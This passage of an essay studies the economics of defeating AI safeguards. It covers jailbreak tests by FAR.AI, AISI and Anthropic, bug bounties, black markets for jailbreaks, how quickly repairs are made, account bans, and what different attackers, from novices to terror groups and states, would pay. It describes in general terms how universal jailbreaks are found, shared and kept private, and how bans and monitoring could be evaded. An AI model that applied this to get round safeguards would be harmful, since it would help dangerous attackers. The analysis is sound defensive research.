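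This lower bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried and what each cost to test. It would be the same for a model that the attacks had almost broken as for one that nobody could ever break. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound in biology. FAR.AI could raise the bound tenfold by running ten times as many random attacks, provided they all failed too.

Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. That is a little too strong, because the calculation sets a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will get lucky and spend less. If each try had exactly a 0.3% chance of success, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 33 tries, spending roughly a tenth of the $14,200.

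More importantly, the bound covers only people who pick at random from FAR.AI's pool of combinations. The 500 expert attacks failed, which is some reassurance about people who choose more carefully from the same pool, but it is no evidence about attacks made from parts outside it.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Anthropic's first trial. Participants had no success in 3,000 hours, so if every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the rate was probably below one per 1,000 hours. Four people in the later public challenge then succeeded in about 50 hours each. The two trials used different tests of success, but the results also conflict less than they appear to because hundreds of other entrants in the challenge spent time and failed. A few talented people can be quick even when the average rate of discovery is low, and they matter more than the average for a harm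 that one attacker could cause alone.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. But according to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing up to its release in July 2026, and often needed only hours to develop them. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them.

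FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's experts developed one in six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried.

The main reason for the difference is that FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, while the institute's specialists could learn from each failure. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses, because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

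They also had information that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its safety policy and the reasoning of the model that enforces it, and told them immediately how its classifiers had labelled each message. An outsider would have to infer all this from which messages got through. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more hours than the institute did, though nobody has published a measurement of how many more.

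Timing may also explain some of the gap. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, a few days after its release. By then, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 can't serve as an estimate of S for GPT-5.6 Sol, because S is the cost of the cheapest way through and hiring a specialist might cost less. Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak is $26,000, which works out at $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. At that rate, $14,200 would pay for about 27 hours of a specialist's work. One tester needed six hours, and if an outside specialist took three times as long, the jailbreak would cost about $9,400. The factor of three is a guess, but it would have to be above four and a half for the specialist to cost more than $14,200.

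FAR.AI's result is more informative about people who have no such specialist and rely on techniques already in circulation. Someone who can assemble these techniques has a good chance of defeating Grok 4.5's safeguards but, on this evidence, a poor chance of defeating GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Automated search replaces expert hours with computing time. It breaks weak safeguards with very little computing time, but can still need a lot against strong ones. OpenAI, for example, used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

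### Does a jailbreak spoil the answers?

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model less accurate, which lowers s, the chance that the attack succeeds.

Timm and colleagues cite two papers on whether jailbreaking makes a model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) showed that jailbreaks can damage a model's abilities. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu et al., 2026) found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. Both can be right if the loss was limited to weaker models, in which case it will help developers little from now on. Timm and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the loss for safety. They did not check whether the answers they obtained were correct.

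The best evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse comes from Anthropic's public challenge, where the grader marked each answer by how many of the expected details it contained. The average marks for successful jailbreaks on the eight questions add up to 38.7, compared with about 56 for a model without safeguards, so the jailbroken answers had roughly 69% of the detail of that model's answers.

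However, entrants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, and on six of the eight questions their average mark was within 0.2 of the pass mark. This suggests that the marks mostly reflect where people stopped, and Anthropic thinks that stopping at the pass mark explains much of the gap. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

Anthropic's other experiment avoids this problem. Twenty-four people with a scientific or technical background, but no experience in biology, had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. A third could use only the internet, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists marked the plans.

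The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, so in this trial the safeguards removed nearly all the model's help even after a jailbreak had defeated them. But the trial tested only one jailbreak and had eight people per group, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at the start, and Anthropic gave them an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks make a model less helpful to the same degree.

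Results from 2026 suggest the opposite, at least for cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of practical computer security tasks, with the blocking switched off. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreaks the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

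These results don't refute Anthropic's, because the models were a year newer and the subject was different. In programming, a model can run its code, see whether it works, and correct its mistakes, which may help it recover from an awkward prompt. Still, the results show that some jailbreaks barely reduce answer quality. A safety argument that relies on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers needs a test of that particular model and domain with the best known jailbreak.

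With OpenAI's blocking switched on, the model solved only 10% of the tasks using the same jailbreak, and none after further repairs. The model was as capable as before, but the safeguards interrupted it. CyberGym tasks can involve hundreds of separate steps, and one blocked step may ruin the whole attempt. If the safeguards stop a jailbroken model at just 1% of steps, independently each time, its chance of getting through 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An attacker can keep trying and would need seven or eight attempts on average to succeed, but the developer may notice and close the account first.

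## What do later attackers pay once one person has found a way through?

The trials mostly measured the effort needed to find a jailbreak. The next attacker may only need to search the web for it or buy it. If a winner of Anthropic's public challenge had spent 50 hours finding a jailbreak and then posted it online, S for everyone else would have fallen to the time it takes to find the post and use the jailbreak.

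Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks after making Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026. It rates discoverability, which is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, separately from ease of weaponization, which is how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work to obtain, or that a trusted person has reported and kept confidential, gets zero. The discoverability rating is likely to go out of date first, because a confidential jailbreak deserves the full score once somebody leaks it, even though the model hasn't changed.

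A simple way to write a later attacker's evasion cost is

S = k × min(D, P) + L + B,

where D is the cost of finding a jailbreak, P is the cost of getting one from somebody else, and k is the number of jailbreaks the attacker uses up before the project is finished. L is the labour of applying them to each question, and B is the cost of bans. Suppose a project needs help throughout 84 days and each jailbreak works for ten days before the developer repairs it. Then k is nine, and an expert who finds each jailbreak in 50 hours spends 450 hours on the search. Someone who copies jailbreaks from a public forum pays almost nothing nine times over, provided that a new one appears whenever the old one fails.

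The challenge's entrants spent three hours or more on their last question, which suggests that L can be large even when P is zero.

### How fast developers can repair a jailbreak

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic judged that someone building a weapon was most likely to get sustained help through a public universal jailbreak, one that turns up in an internet search for a term like "jailbreak". With its new classifiers in place, it expected effective ones to be public on no more than 10 to 20% of days.

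Anthropic gave several reasons for this forecast. Intensive testing had found very few such jailbreaks. Most users had little reason to look for them, because the classifiers blocked a narrow range of subjects and people with legitimate needs could apply for an exemption. Anthropic also expected to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

Adjusting the classifiers often takes one to ten days. If a jailbreak exposes a more basic weakness, Anthropic may have to develop a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The forecast's limits of one day in ten and one day in five come to about 36 and 73 days a year. Within those limits, public jailbreaks that lasted five days each could appear about seven to fifteen times a year, but a single one that took two months to repair would exceed the lower limit and use up most of the higher one.

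Anthropic tested the quick kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming. It divided them into an older and a newer half, had a language model write variations on the older jailbreaks, and trained a classifier on the variations. The share of attacks in the newer half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days more.

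If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about nine attempts per answer at an 11% success rate and about 189 at 0.53%. The extra failures would also give the developer far more chances to detect the attacker. But an average this low can include one jailbreak that still works every time. The people who wrote the newer attacks were also working against the old classifiers, so they had no chance to adapt to the repair. The test is therefore good evidence that retraining stops attacks similar to those already seen, but weak evidence that it would stop someone who studies the repaired system. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around such repairs entirely.

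Repairs can also make the safeguards block more harmless questions. On some sets of harmless questions, such as advanced biology, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5%, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks training on more examples of harmless biology would probably fix this.

A test can understate the effect of repairs if testers work faster than real attackers. In the imaginary system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found or received. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of questions in an afternoon, before any retraining, but a real novice has other work to do and can use only a few answers a day. The developer in their example therefore also retrains after every three answers during the test. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can make several variations of one that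 worked, give them to different testers, and see how each fares.

How quickly a developer must repair its safeguards depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared and defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the permitted level because the simulated attackers made progress slowly, so a developer that could respond within one month would do so in time. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, a response after a month would be too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

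### What a few usable days are worth

For a project that lasts 84 days (twelve weeks), Anthropic's forecast implies about 8 usable days if public jailbreaks are available 10% of the time, and about 17 if they are available 20% of the time.

The spacing of the days when a jailbreak works matters a lot to an attacker whose questions arise as the work goes on. If a jailbreak works every tenth day, an attacker who runs into a problem on a random day waits about four days on average for help. If five days with a working jailbreak alternate with 45 days without one, availability is still 10%, but the average wait is about 20 days. A novice may have a dozen such problems, each arising from the attempt to solve the last, and the waits would then add up to about seven weeks in the first case and about eight months in the second.

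An attacker who can ask everything in advance is hardly affected. Working eight hours a day and spending three hours on each question, they could ask 22 questions in 8.4 days and 44 in 16.8 days, which might cover much of what a novice needs. The three-hour figure comes from skilled jailbreakers who had a grader to guide them, so a novice may need longer. Attackers may need less time if someone publishes a better jailbreak.

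Anthropic provisionally left short interactions with the model out of its main analysis. It thinks that people with months to spend would benefit more from continuing advice, but it admits some uncertainty, since a novice might quickly get a very useful plan and then spend months carrying it out alone.

Eight days is also enough time for a specialist who lacks one or two facts, or for a fraudster who needs only an afternoon. While a good jailbreak is public, S is close to zero for both.

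### Jailbreaks that stay private

An attacker who finds their own jailbreak must still spend D, but may be able to use it for longer because nobody else knows about it. Anthropic thinks a private jailbreak is unlikely to help for long, because the attacker would have to find it well before any of the bounty hunters, hobbyists and professional testers searching the same system. Once one of them reports or posts it, Anthropic can fix the weakness.

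That argument depends on how many jailbreaks there are to find. Suppose there were ten, all equally easy to find, and other people found five of them each month. A jailbreak that one person kept private would have a 50% chance of staying undiscovered for its first month. If there were 200, the chance would be 97.5%. The AI Frontiers report of tens to hundreds in two leading models is evidence that the number can be large. But Anthropic found that training against one category of jailbreak can also stop attacks of an entirely new type, so a private jailbreak may stop working even if nobody else discovers it. Using it may also reveal it, because Anthropic's monitoring looks for jailbreaks in past conversations.

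Discovery may also have become harder. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a later system, finding one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the discovery rate for universal jailbreaks was below about one per 570 hours. The 3,000 hours without success in Anthropic's first trial gave a stricter limit of one per 1,000 hours, so the newer result alone can't show that D has risen. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which a classifier that examined questions and answers together more than halved the number of successful attempts by human testers.

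The third possibility is that the attacker buys the method privately from the finder. The finder must then sell only to people who will not tell Anthropic, and the attacker must be one of those people and accept the risk that the purchase will attract attention. Anthropic thinks this combination is also unlikely. Whether it is right depends partly on how much a seller could earn.

### Bounties as a measure of price

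A bounty gives someone who finds a jailbreak a legal buyer for it. Anthropic's rewards in 2025 ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. A person who found a jailbreak in 50 hours and won the top reward would have earned $520 an hour. But if finding one takes nearly 900 hours on average, counting failed attempts, as in the earlier illustration, the same reward comes to $29 an hour.

Rewards have risen since these programmes began. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a maximum of $25,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), whose terms are dated March 2026, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. The company selects participants from applicants and gives them free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers.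 Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed, which helps to keep P high. Anthropic also wants people to report public jailbreaks through this programme, and it runs a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000, for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and made the programme permanent. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, as NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports, and may receive smaller sums for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) in effect offered more for a reusable prompt, with $25,000 for one that got answers to all ten of the company's questions but only $10,000 for getting the ten answers with several prompts.

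If experts regularly collect a reward, they can find jailbreaks for less than that amount. If nobody collects it, that suggests finding one costs more, but only for the people the developer has admitted to the programme. Bounties are a poorer guide to what criminals would pay, because the developer sets them. OpenAI's general programme for software flaws now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak, but it doesn't show that criminals value jailbreaks less than software flaws.

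### When a black market would pay more

A criminal who finds a jailbreak can sell it many times until somebody exposes it, while a developer will pay for it only once. Schechter and Smith's calculation for a thief with an unreported software flaw also applies here. If each sale brings in $2,000 and has a 10% chance of leading to a repair, the finder can expect ten sales and $20,000, which is less than Anthropic's top reward of $35,000. If the chance is only 5%, the finder can expect $40,000, which is more than the reward, ignoring the risk of arrest.

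The bounty also makes it hard to sell a jailbreak cheaply. Someone who bought a new one for $2,000 could report it to Anthropic and collect up to $35,000, so the seller has to charge more or choose customers carefully. Anthropic's maximum is slightly above the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues set as the limit of a novice's budget. In their example, the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. Anthropic's bounty is a less reliable barrier than those purchases, because Anthropic doesn't admit everyone to the program, pays only for new jailbreaks, and decides how much each is worth.

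A seller could get around this by keeping the jailbreak secret and selling only answers. The customers would never learn the technique, so they could not claim the bounty. At $500 each, a price a novice could easily afford, a hundred customers would bring in $50,000. But the seller would know what the customers were asking and might refuse to help with a weapon for fear of the consequences.

Anthropic pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on sale. The firms also look for stolen access keys, especially from organisations exempt from the classifiers, because a thief with such a key might not need a jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty, Anthropic says it may raise the bounty or recruit more researchers. It has committed to investigating any change that could seriously weaken its safety argument and to acting on it within 30 days.

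### Protections with a known price

Criminals have long been able to pay to get past a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites ask visitors to type because people can read it more easily than software can. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), tested eight services that charged between $1 and $20 per thousand solutions. Most of the services employed low-paid workers and got 86% to 89% of the answers right. The workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to 75 cents or less in 2010, as employers moved to countries with lower wages.

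Software that reads CAPTCHAs resembles a universal jailbreak because it is expensive to create and almost free to reuse. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time. It would need more than 65 million uses to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, and a website could change its CAPTCHA long before then. News of a program that could read reCaptcha, a popular CAPTCHA, came out in December 2009, and by late January reCaptcha's images had changed. The operator of one solving service called new programs "a big waste of time", saying they stopped working too quickly.

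Fast repairs therefore made the reusable method unprofitable, and attackers went back to paying for each use. This did not protect websites very well, because almost anyone can solve a CAPTCHA and the price fell to a tenth of a cent. Expert jailbreaking costs far more. At three hours per question and $520 an hour, one answer would cost $1,560 and 50 would cost $78,000. The price could still collapse if software replaced the expert, and automated searches for jailbreaks already exist.

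AI developers also have a harder job than the websites did. Motoyama and colleagues point out that in most security contests, the attacker keeps producing new variations and the defender has to recognise them, which is usually much more difficult. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website produces the variations. A developer who uses a classifier to look for disguised requests is back in the defender's usual position, so repairs may discourage jailbreakers less than they discouraged people who wrote CAPTCHA software.

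Even a tiny fee can help against large-scale abuse. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a commentary from Princeton's technology policy centre, argues that a fee of $0.002 per CAPTCHA still makes spamming more expensive, and that only evidence can settle whether it deters enough spam. At $0.002 each, a million CAPTCHAs would cost a spammer $2,000, but 50 questions about a weapon would cost someone only ten cents.

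### What a ban costs

Banning an attacker's account costs them the price of a new one. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues found Mail.ru email accounts on sale for $5 per thousand and Yahoo accounts for $8. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much, or roughly 5 to 80 cents each. For the accompanying paper, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. They found that criminals relied heavily on free internet phone services to get past phone verification.

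An attacker could replace a hundred banned accounts for $80, at 80 cents each. Bans therefore add much to S only if the identity check is hard to pass repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues suggest using a government login service for this check, and they measure the effect of bans separately from the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead of closing the account. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

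Suppose a tester spends 50 hours finding a jailbreak and would have been banned 20 times along the way. Replacing the banned accounts would bring the total to 51 hours if each new account took three minutes to open, or 210 hours if each required a new identity that took eight hours to arrange. Someone who copies the finished jailbreak avoids most of those bans, because most of the suspicious failed attempts happen during the search. Identity checks therefore add more time to finding a jailbreak than to reusing one, unless the developer can detect the jailbreak itself and close the account of each person who tries it.

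## Which attackers does a delay of hours, days or months stop?

The hours testers need to get past a model's safeguards can help predict whether an attacker will be stopped only if we know who is attacking. Suppose a specialist needs ten hours. A teenager who is only curious about what the chatbot will say will lose interest long before then, and an untrained person working alone may never succeed. But the delay will hardly matter to a group that has spent three years trying to build a weapon.

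| Attacker | Skill | Money | Patience | Fear of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious or impulsive user | Little | Next to nothing | Minutes, perhaps an evening | High, once they think about it |
| Lone novice | Little or none that is relevant | Less than $30,000 | More than two weeks | High, unless they expect to die in the attack |
| Organised group | Some trained members, and the means to recruit more | Thousands to millions of dollars | Months or years | Moderate, since arrests can end the project |
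| State | Experts in every field it needs | Up to $1 billion for one operation | Years | Little fear of prosecution, but spying needs secrecy |

The novice's figures of $30,000 and two weeks come from the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, and the state's budget comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The other entries are rough judgements. Attackers can also change category, since a novice can join a group and a group can work for a state.

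RAND studied how to prevent theft of a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. It sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them. Each level includes all the abilities of those below it. OC3 covers a wide mix of attackers, including hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. OC5 is a top-priority operation by a leading state, comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public, work for years and can draw on state resources. The curious user and the lone novice belong near the bottom of this scale, most organised groups around OC3, and states at OC4 or OC5.

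The scale measures how well an attacker can break into an organisation and steal from it, not how much harm they could do with a model's answers. A cult with good chemists and no hackers would rank low, although a forbidden answer about chemistry might be far more useful to it than to a gang of skilled thieves. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about what attackers at the lower three levels could do than about the upper two, so the scale is least certain for the most capable attackers.

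### People who give up within an evening

Some people who ask a model for something dangerous are testing it or are briefly angry. A refusal may be enough to stop them, and it also reminds them that somebody might be watching.

Clymer and colleagues leave these people out of their calculation by counting only projects on which someone spends more than two weeks. That makes sense for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because they take longer than an evening to make. But an impulsive person can carry out harassment or petty fraud before calming down. Developers have also usually put less effort into protecting against those uses, although even the ten minutes of expert work that Davies reported for less protected subjects may be more than an impulsive amateur can manage.

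There is little direct evidence on how many users stop after one refusal. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's public challenge, where nearly everyone who got past the first question failed to finish. Ordinary users, who haven't volunteered to attack anything, would presumably give up sooner. But some entrants may have tried hard and failed, so it is unclear whether the low completion rate reflects a lack of patience or a lack of skill.

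A delay of an hour probably stops nearly as many of these people as a delay of a month, unless they can find a working jailbreak with a quick web search.

### The lone novice

A novice in the sense used by Clymer and colleagues is more determined. The shortest project that could count as an attempt lasts two weeks, or 112 hours at eight hours a day. Ten hours of jailbreaking would add 9% to that, and 50 hours would add 45%. If, after the first 50 hours, each of 50 questions took another three hours, as the last question did for the quickest entrants in Anthropic's challenge, jailbreaking would take 200 hours in total, more than the rest of the project. That delay should deter many people who had set aside two weeks, but it would matter much less to someone willing to spend a year, or about 2,000 working hours.

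These calculations assume that the novice works as fast as the testers. Clymer and colleagues, however, require red team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, with at least the same resources and a good reason to try. The measured time should then underestimate how long a novice would take, though nobody knows by how much.

Skill is also a barrier separate from time, so a novice may not simply be a slower expert. Someone who has no idea why an attempt failed may not succeed in a thousand hours, just as a weak chess player doesn't beat a grandmaster by taking ten times as long over each move. Some novices will learn as they go, and for them the barrier is a matter of time. For others, the only practical way through is to get a jailbreak from someone else.

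A novice can lack at least three kinds of skill, and safeguards affect them differently. Novices need skill at jailbreaking only because the safeguards exist. They need knowledge of the subject to recognise a wrong answer, which matters more if a jailbreak has made the model less accurate. Practical skill in a laboratory or workshop comes mostly from doing the work. A model can explain a technique and suggest why it went wrong, but the novice still has to carry it out. In Anthropic's small trial of virus planning, a ready-made jailbreak helped novices no more than the internet did. This is weak evidence that giving novices a jailbreak doesn't always make up for the other skills they lack.

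Universal jailbreaks are dangerous mainly because once a specialist has made one, a novice can use it without understanding it or having any skill at jailbreaking. A safeguard that takes an expert a few days to defeat may be an almost complete barrier to a novice, but it may delay them by only an afternoon if a universal jailbreak is available.

The lack of skill that slows novices down also makes them easier to catch, provided that they are attacking a hosted model and the developer is monitoring for misuse. A novice who makes hundreds of failed attempts leaves a much longer record than an expert who succeeds on the twentieth. In the example system, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests is first suspended, then warned, then banned, and a human reviewer can report the worst cases to the authorities.

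### Organised groups

The best-known group to have spent years on such weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had also tried and failed to make biological weapons.

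Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led a research project to find out why. The resulting report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews with important members of the sect, some of them on death row, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. At the report's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a chemist with the right training can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which records these remarks, says the study found that chemical weapons were the more viable choice for terrorists.

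Aum's programme predates AI models, so it can't show whether safeguards work, but it does show how much time and effort a group of this kind will put in. People who devote years to a weapon will not abandon it because tricking a chatbot takes a week. In its failed biological work, the sect had plenty of time but still lacked practical skill. If a model could have supplied part of that skill by advising on each failed step, it might have saved the sect months or years of work, and safeguards would have had to cause a similarly long delay to make the model useless. If the missing skill was mostly manual, the model would have helped less, with or without safeguards. One case isn't enough to tell which is more typical.

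The factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, do use AI chatbots, according to former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They described using chatbots for help with weapons, planning, security and reviewing missions afterwards. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the factions had set up dedicated AI units and organised chatbot training, with foreign trainers involved.

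The safeguards did not stop the group. Juelich found that safety filters did not reliably prevent misuse, according to The Decoder, and former members told her how they had worked around the protections. The filters may still have blocked some requests and slowed the group, though the interviews can't show by how much. They certainly did not make the models useless to it. The press accounts give no sign that developers' monitoring exposed the group, and the public learned of its methods from people who had left it.

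Some of what the group wanted would get past any reasonable filter. One former commander described using AI to learn how to jump over trenches on motorcycles. A motocross club might ask the same thing, and blocking it would annoy many people with little benefit. A higher work factor wouldn't delay such requests, because developers wouldn't try to block them.

The study is also a limited guide to present safeguards. The accounts come from former members, whose memories and motives are hard for outsiders to check. Press reports disagree about when they were interviewed. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. If the earlier dates are right, many of the stories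 concern models that developers have since replaced. Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional, so the study provides little evidence about the much stronger protections around biology. She still treats the findings as a warning, because some former members said the group had previously considered weapons capable of mass casualties.

The finding about training is the most useful one for judging a work factor. A safeguard that takes skill to defeat works against novices acting separately, because each has to learn the skill alone. A group needs only a few people who can get answers out of a model, and those people can do it for the others or teach them how. The safeguard therefore adds only a modest amount of work for the group.

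Looser networks can do some of the same. DW reports that in June, two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, described extremists on Telegram who exchanged prompts, discussed how to get the replies they wanted and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This weakens the assumption that a person acting alone has only their own abilities, because a supporter can use the skills of people they have never met. However, sharing a method in a large channel also makes the developer more likely to hear of it.

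Most terrorists are not necessarily moving toward advanced weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that they will rely on commercial and open tools and that their gains from AI will accumulate rather than come all at once. That seems the most likely course for ordinary violence. Groups like Aum are rare, but they are the attackers a safeguard against catastrophe has to be designed for.

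A delay of months wouldn't change such a group's aims, but it would give the police longer to find the group, and its members longer to quarrel, run out of money or go to an informer. The value of the delay therefore depends on somebody using the time, because a group can wait it out in a country where the police are not looking.

### States

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did most of the work, and the attackers broke into a small number of their targets. Safeguards inside and around the model did not stop the attackers from starting, but monitoring exposed them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. This is the company's own account of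 an operation it caught, and the number it missed is unknown.

Losing the accounts probably did the attackers little harm. Exposure may have hurt them badly, since an espionage campaign loses much of its value when the victims know about it. States have little fear of prosecution, but they may give up an operation that is likely to become public. The chance of detection is therefore more likely to deter them than the hours needed to find a jailbreak.

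A state can easily afford 50 hours of expert jailbreaking, which costs $26,000 at the $520 an hour used earlier. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and the lower figure would cover this cost more than 15,000 times.

Even $26,000 may be too high. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the price of a single attack, such as the $500,000 somebody might pay for a way to take control of a computer through its web browser. A state that already has the staff and tools pays much less for each further use. The same would apply to a permanent team of jailbreakers, whose members would learn from each attempt, keep several methods in reserve and switch to another when a developer blocked one. Once the team was trained, each further jailbreak might cost only a day's wages.

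A delay of months can still help against a state if defenders use the time. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can offer it first to people who fix software, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6 Astra. A state that gets the same help three months later will find some of the flaws already fixed. The delay reduces what the state gains only if the repairs happen in time, and it doesn't deter the state.

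### Is ten hours too little to matter?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for managing the most serious risks from its models. Anthropic released a heavily revised version on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The release prompted an argument about what the earlier versions had achieved, particularly whether Anthropic's work on jailbreaks had made any real difference to a serious attacker.

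One critic estimated that jailbreaking basically any model takes roughly ten hours of effort. That is a tiny part of the time it takes to build a biological weapon, so safeguards would be at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building one. The critic granted that nobody had published an easy-to-develop universal jailbreak. But a determined attacker could get by with a separate jailbreak for each question, which seemed to the critic to be the relevant test.

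A reply pointed out that the critic's example concerned a chemical weapon, whereas a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of its stronger protections had limited the claim to biological weapons. Getting comparable help with dangerous pathogens would probably be much harder, especially against the classifiers of 2026. The critic conceded that this might be right. The reply also accepted that a focus on universal jailbreaks is poorly justified if the attackers have jailbreakers of their own.

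The people who ran the chemical demonstration then said that they had overlooked the footnote, but had later found a general method that also worked for biology, in about 40 person-hours. They reported it, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

The critic's arithmetic is hard to fault for an organised group. If ten people work full time on a weapon for three years, at 2,000 hours a year each, they spend 60,000 hours on it. Ten hours is less than 0.02% of that, and 40 hours is less than 0.07%. The increase from ten hours to 40 shows that biology was better guarded, but it would not change any decision such a group had to make.

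Repairs to the safeguards and repeated questions add to the burden. If the group needed constant help, and repairs forced it to find a new 40-hour jailbreak every ten days, it would need about 110 jailbreaks in three years. That would take 4,400 hours, or roughly 7% of its work. If it had no universal jailbreak and spent ten hours on each question, 50 questions would take 500 hours, a little under 1%. This extra work is not negligible, but it would not stop people who had already committed to a three-year project.

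The comparison comes out differently for the lone novice. Five hundred hours is more than twelve weeks of full-time work before the novice has made anything. The critic's figure of ten hours is also for an expert. The claim that separate questions are easy for "anyone who tries" is doubtful because most people who might try have never done it before and can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Someone in the same discussion raised this last problem, which is serious in a project where a mistake may injure the attacker or attract the police.

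Another participant noted that even if getting one answer takes only ten hours, an attacker has to send many queries to find a way to get it, which gives the developer's monitoring more chances to detect the attack. This helps against novices and, to some extent, against groups that have to keep asking, but much less against a team that practises on another model first or needs only a few answers.

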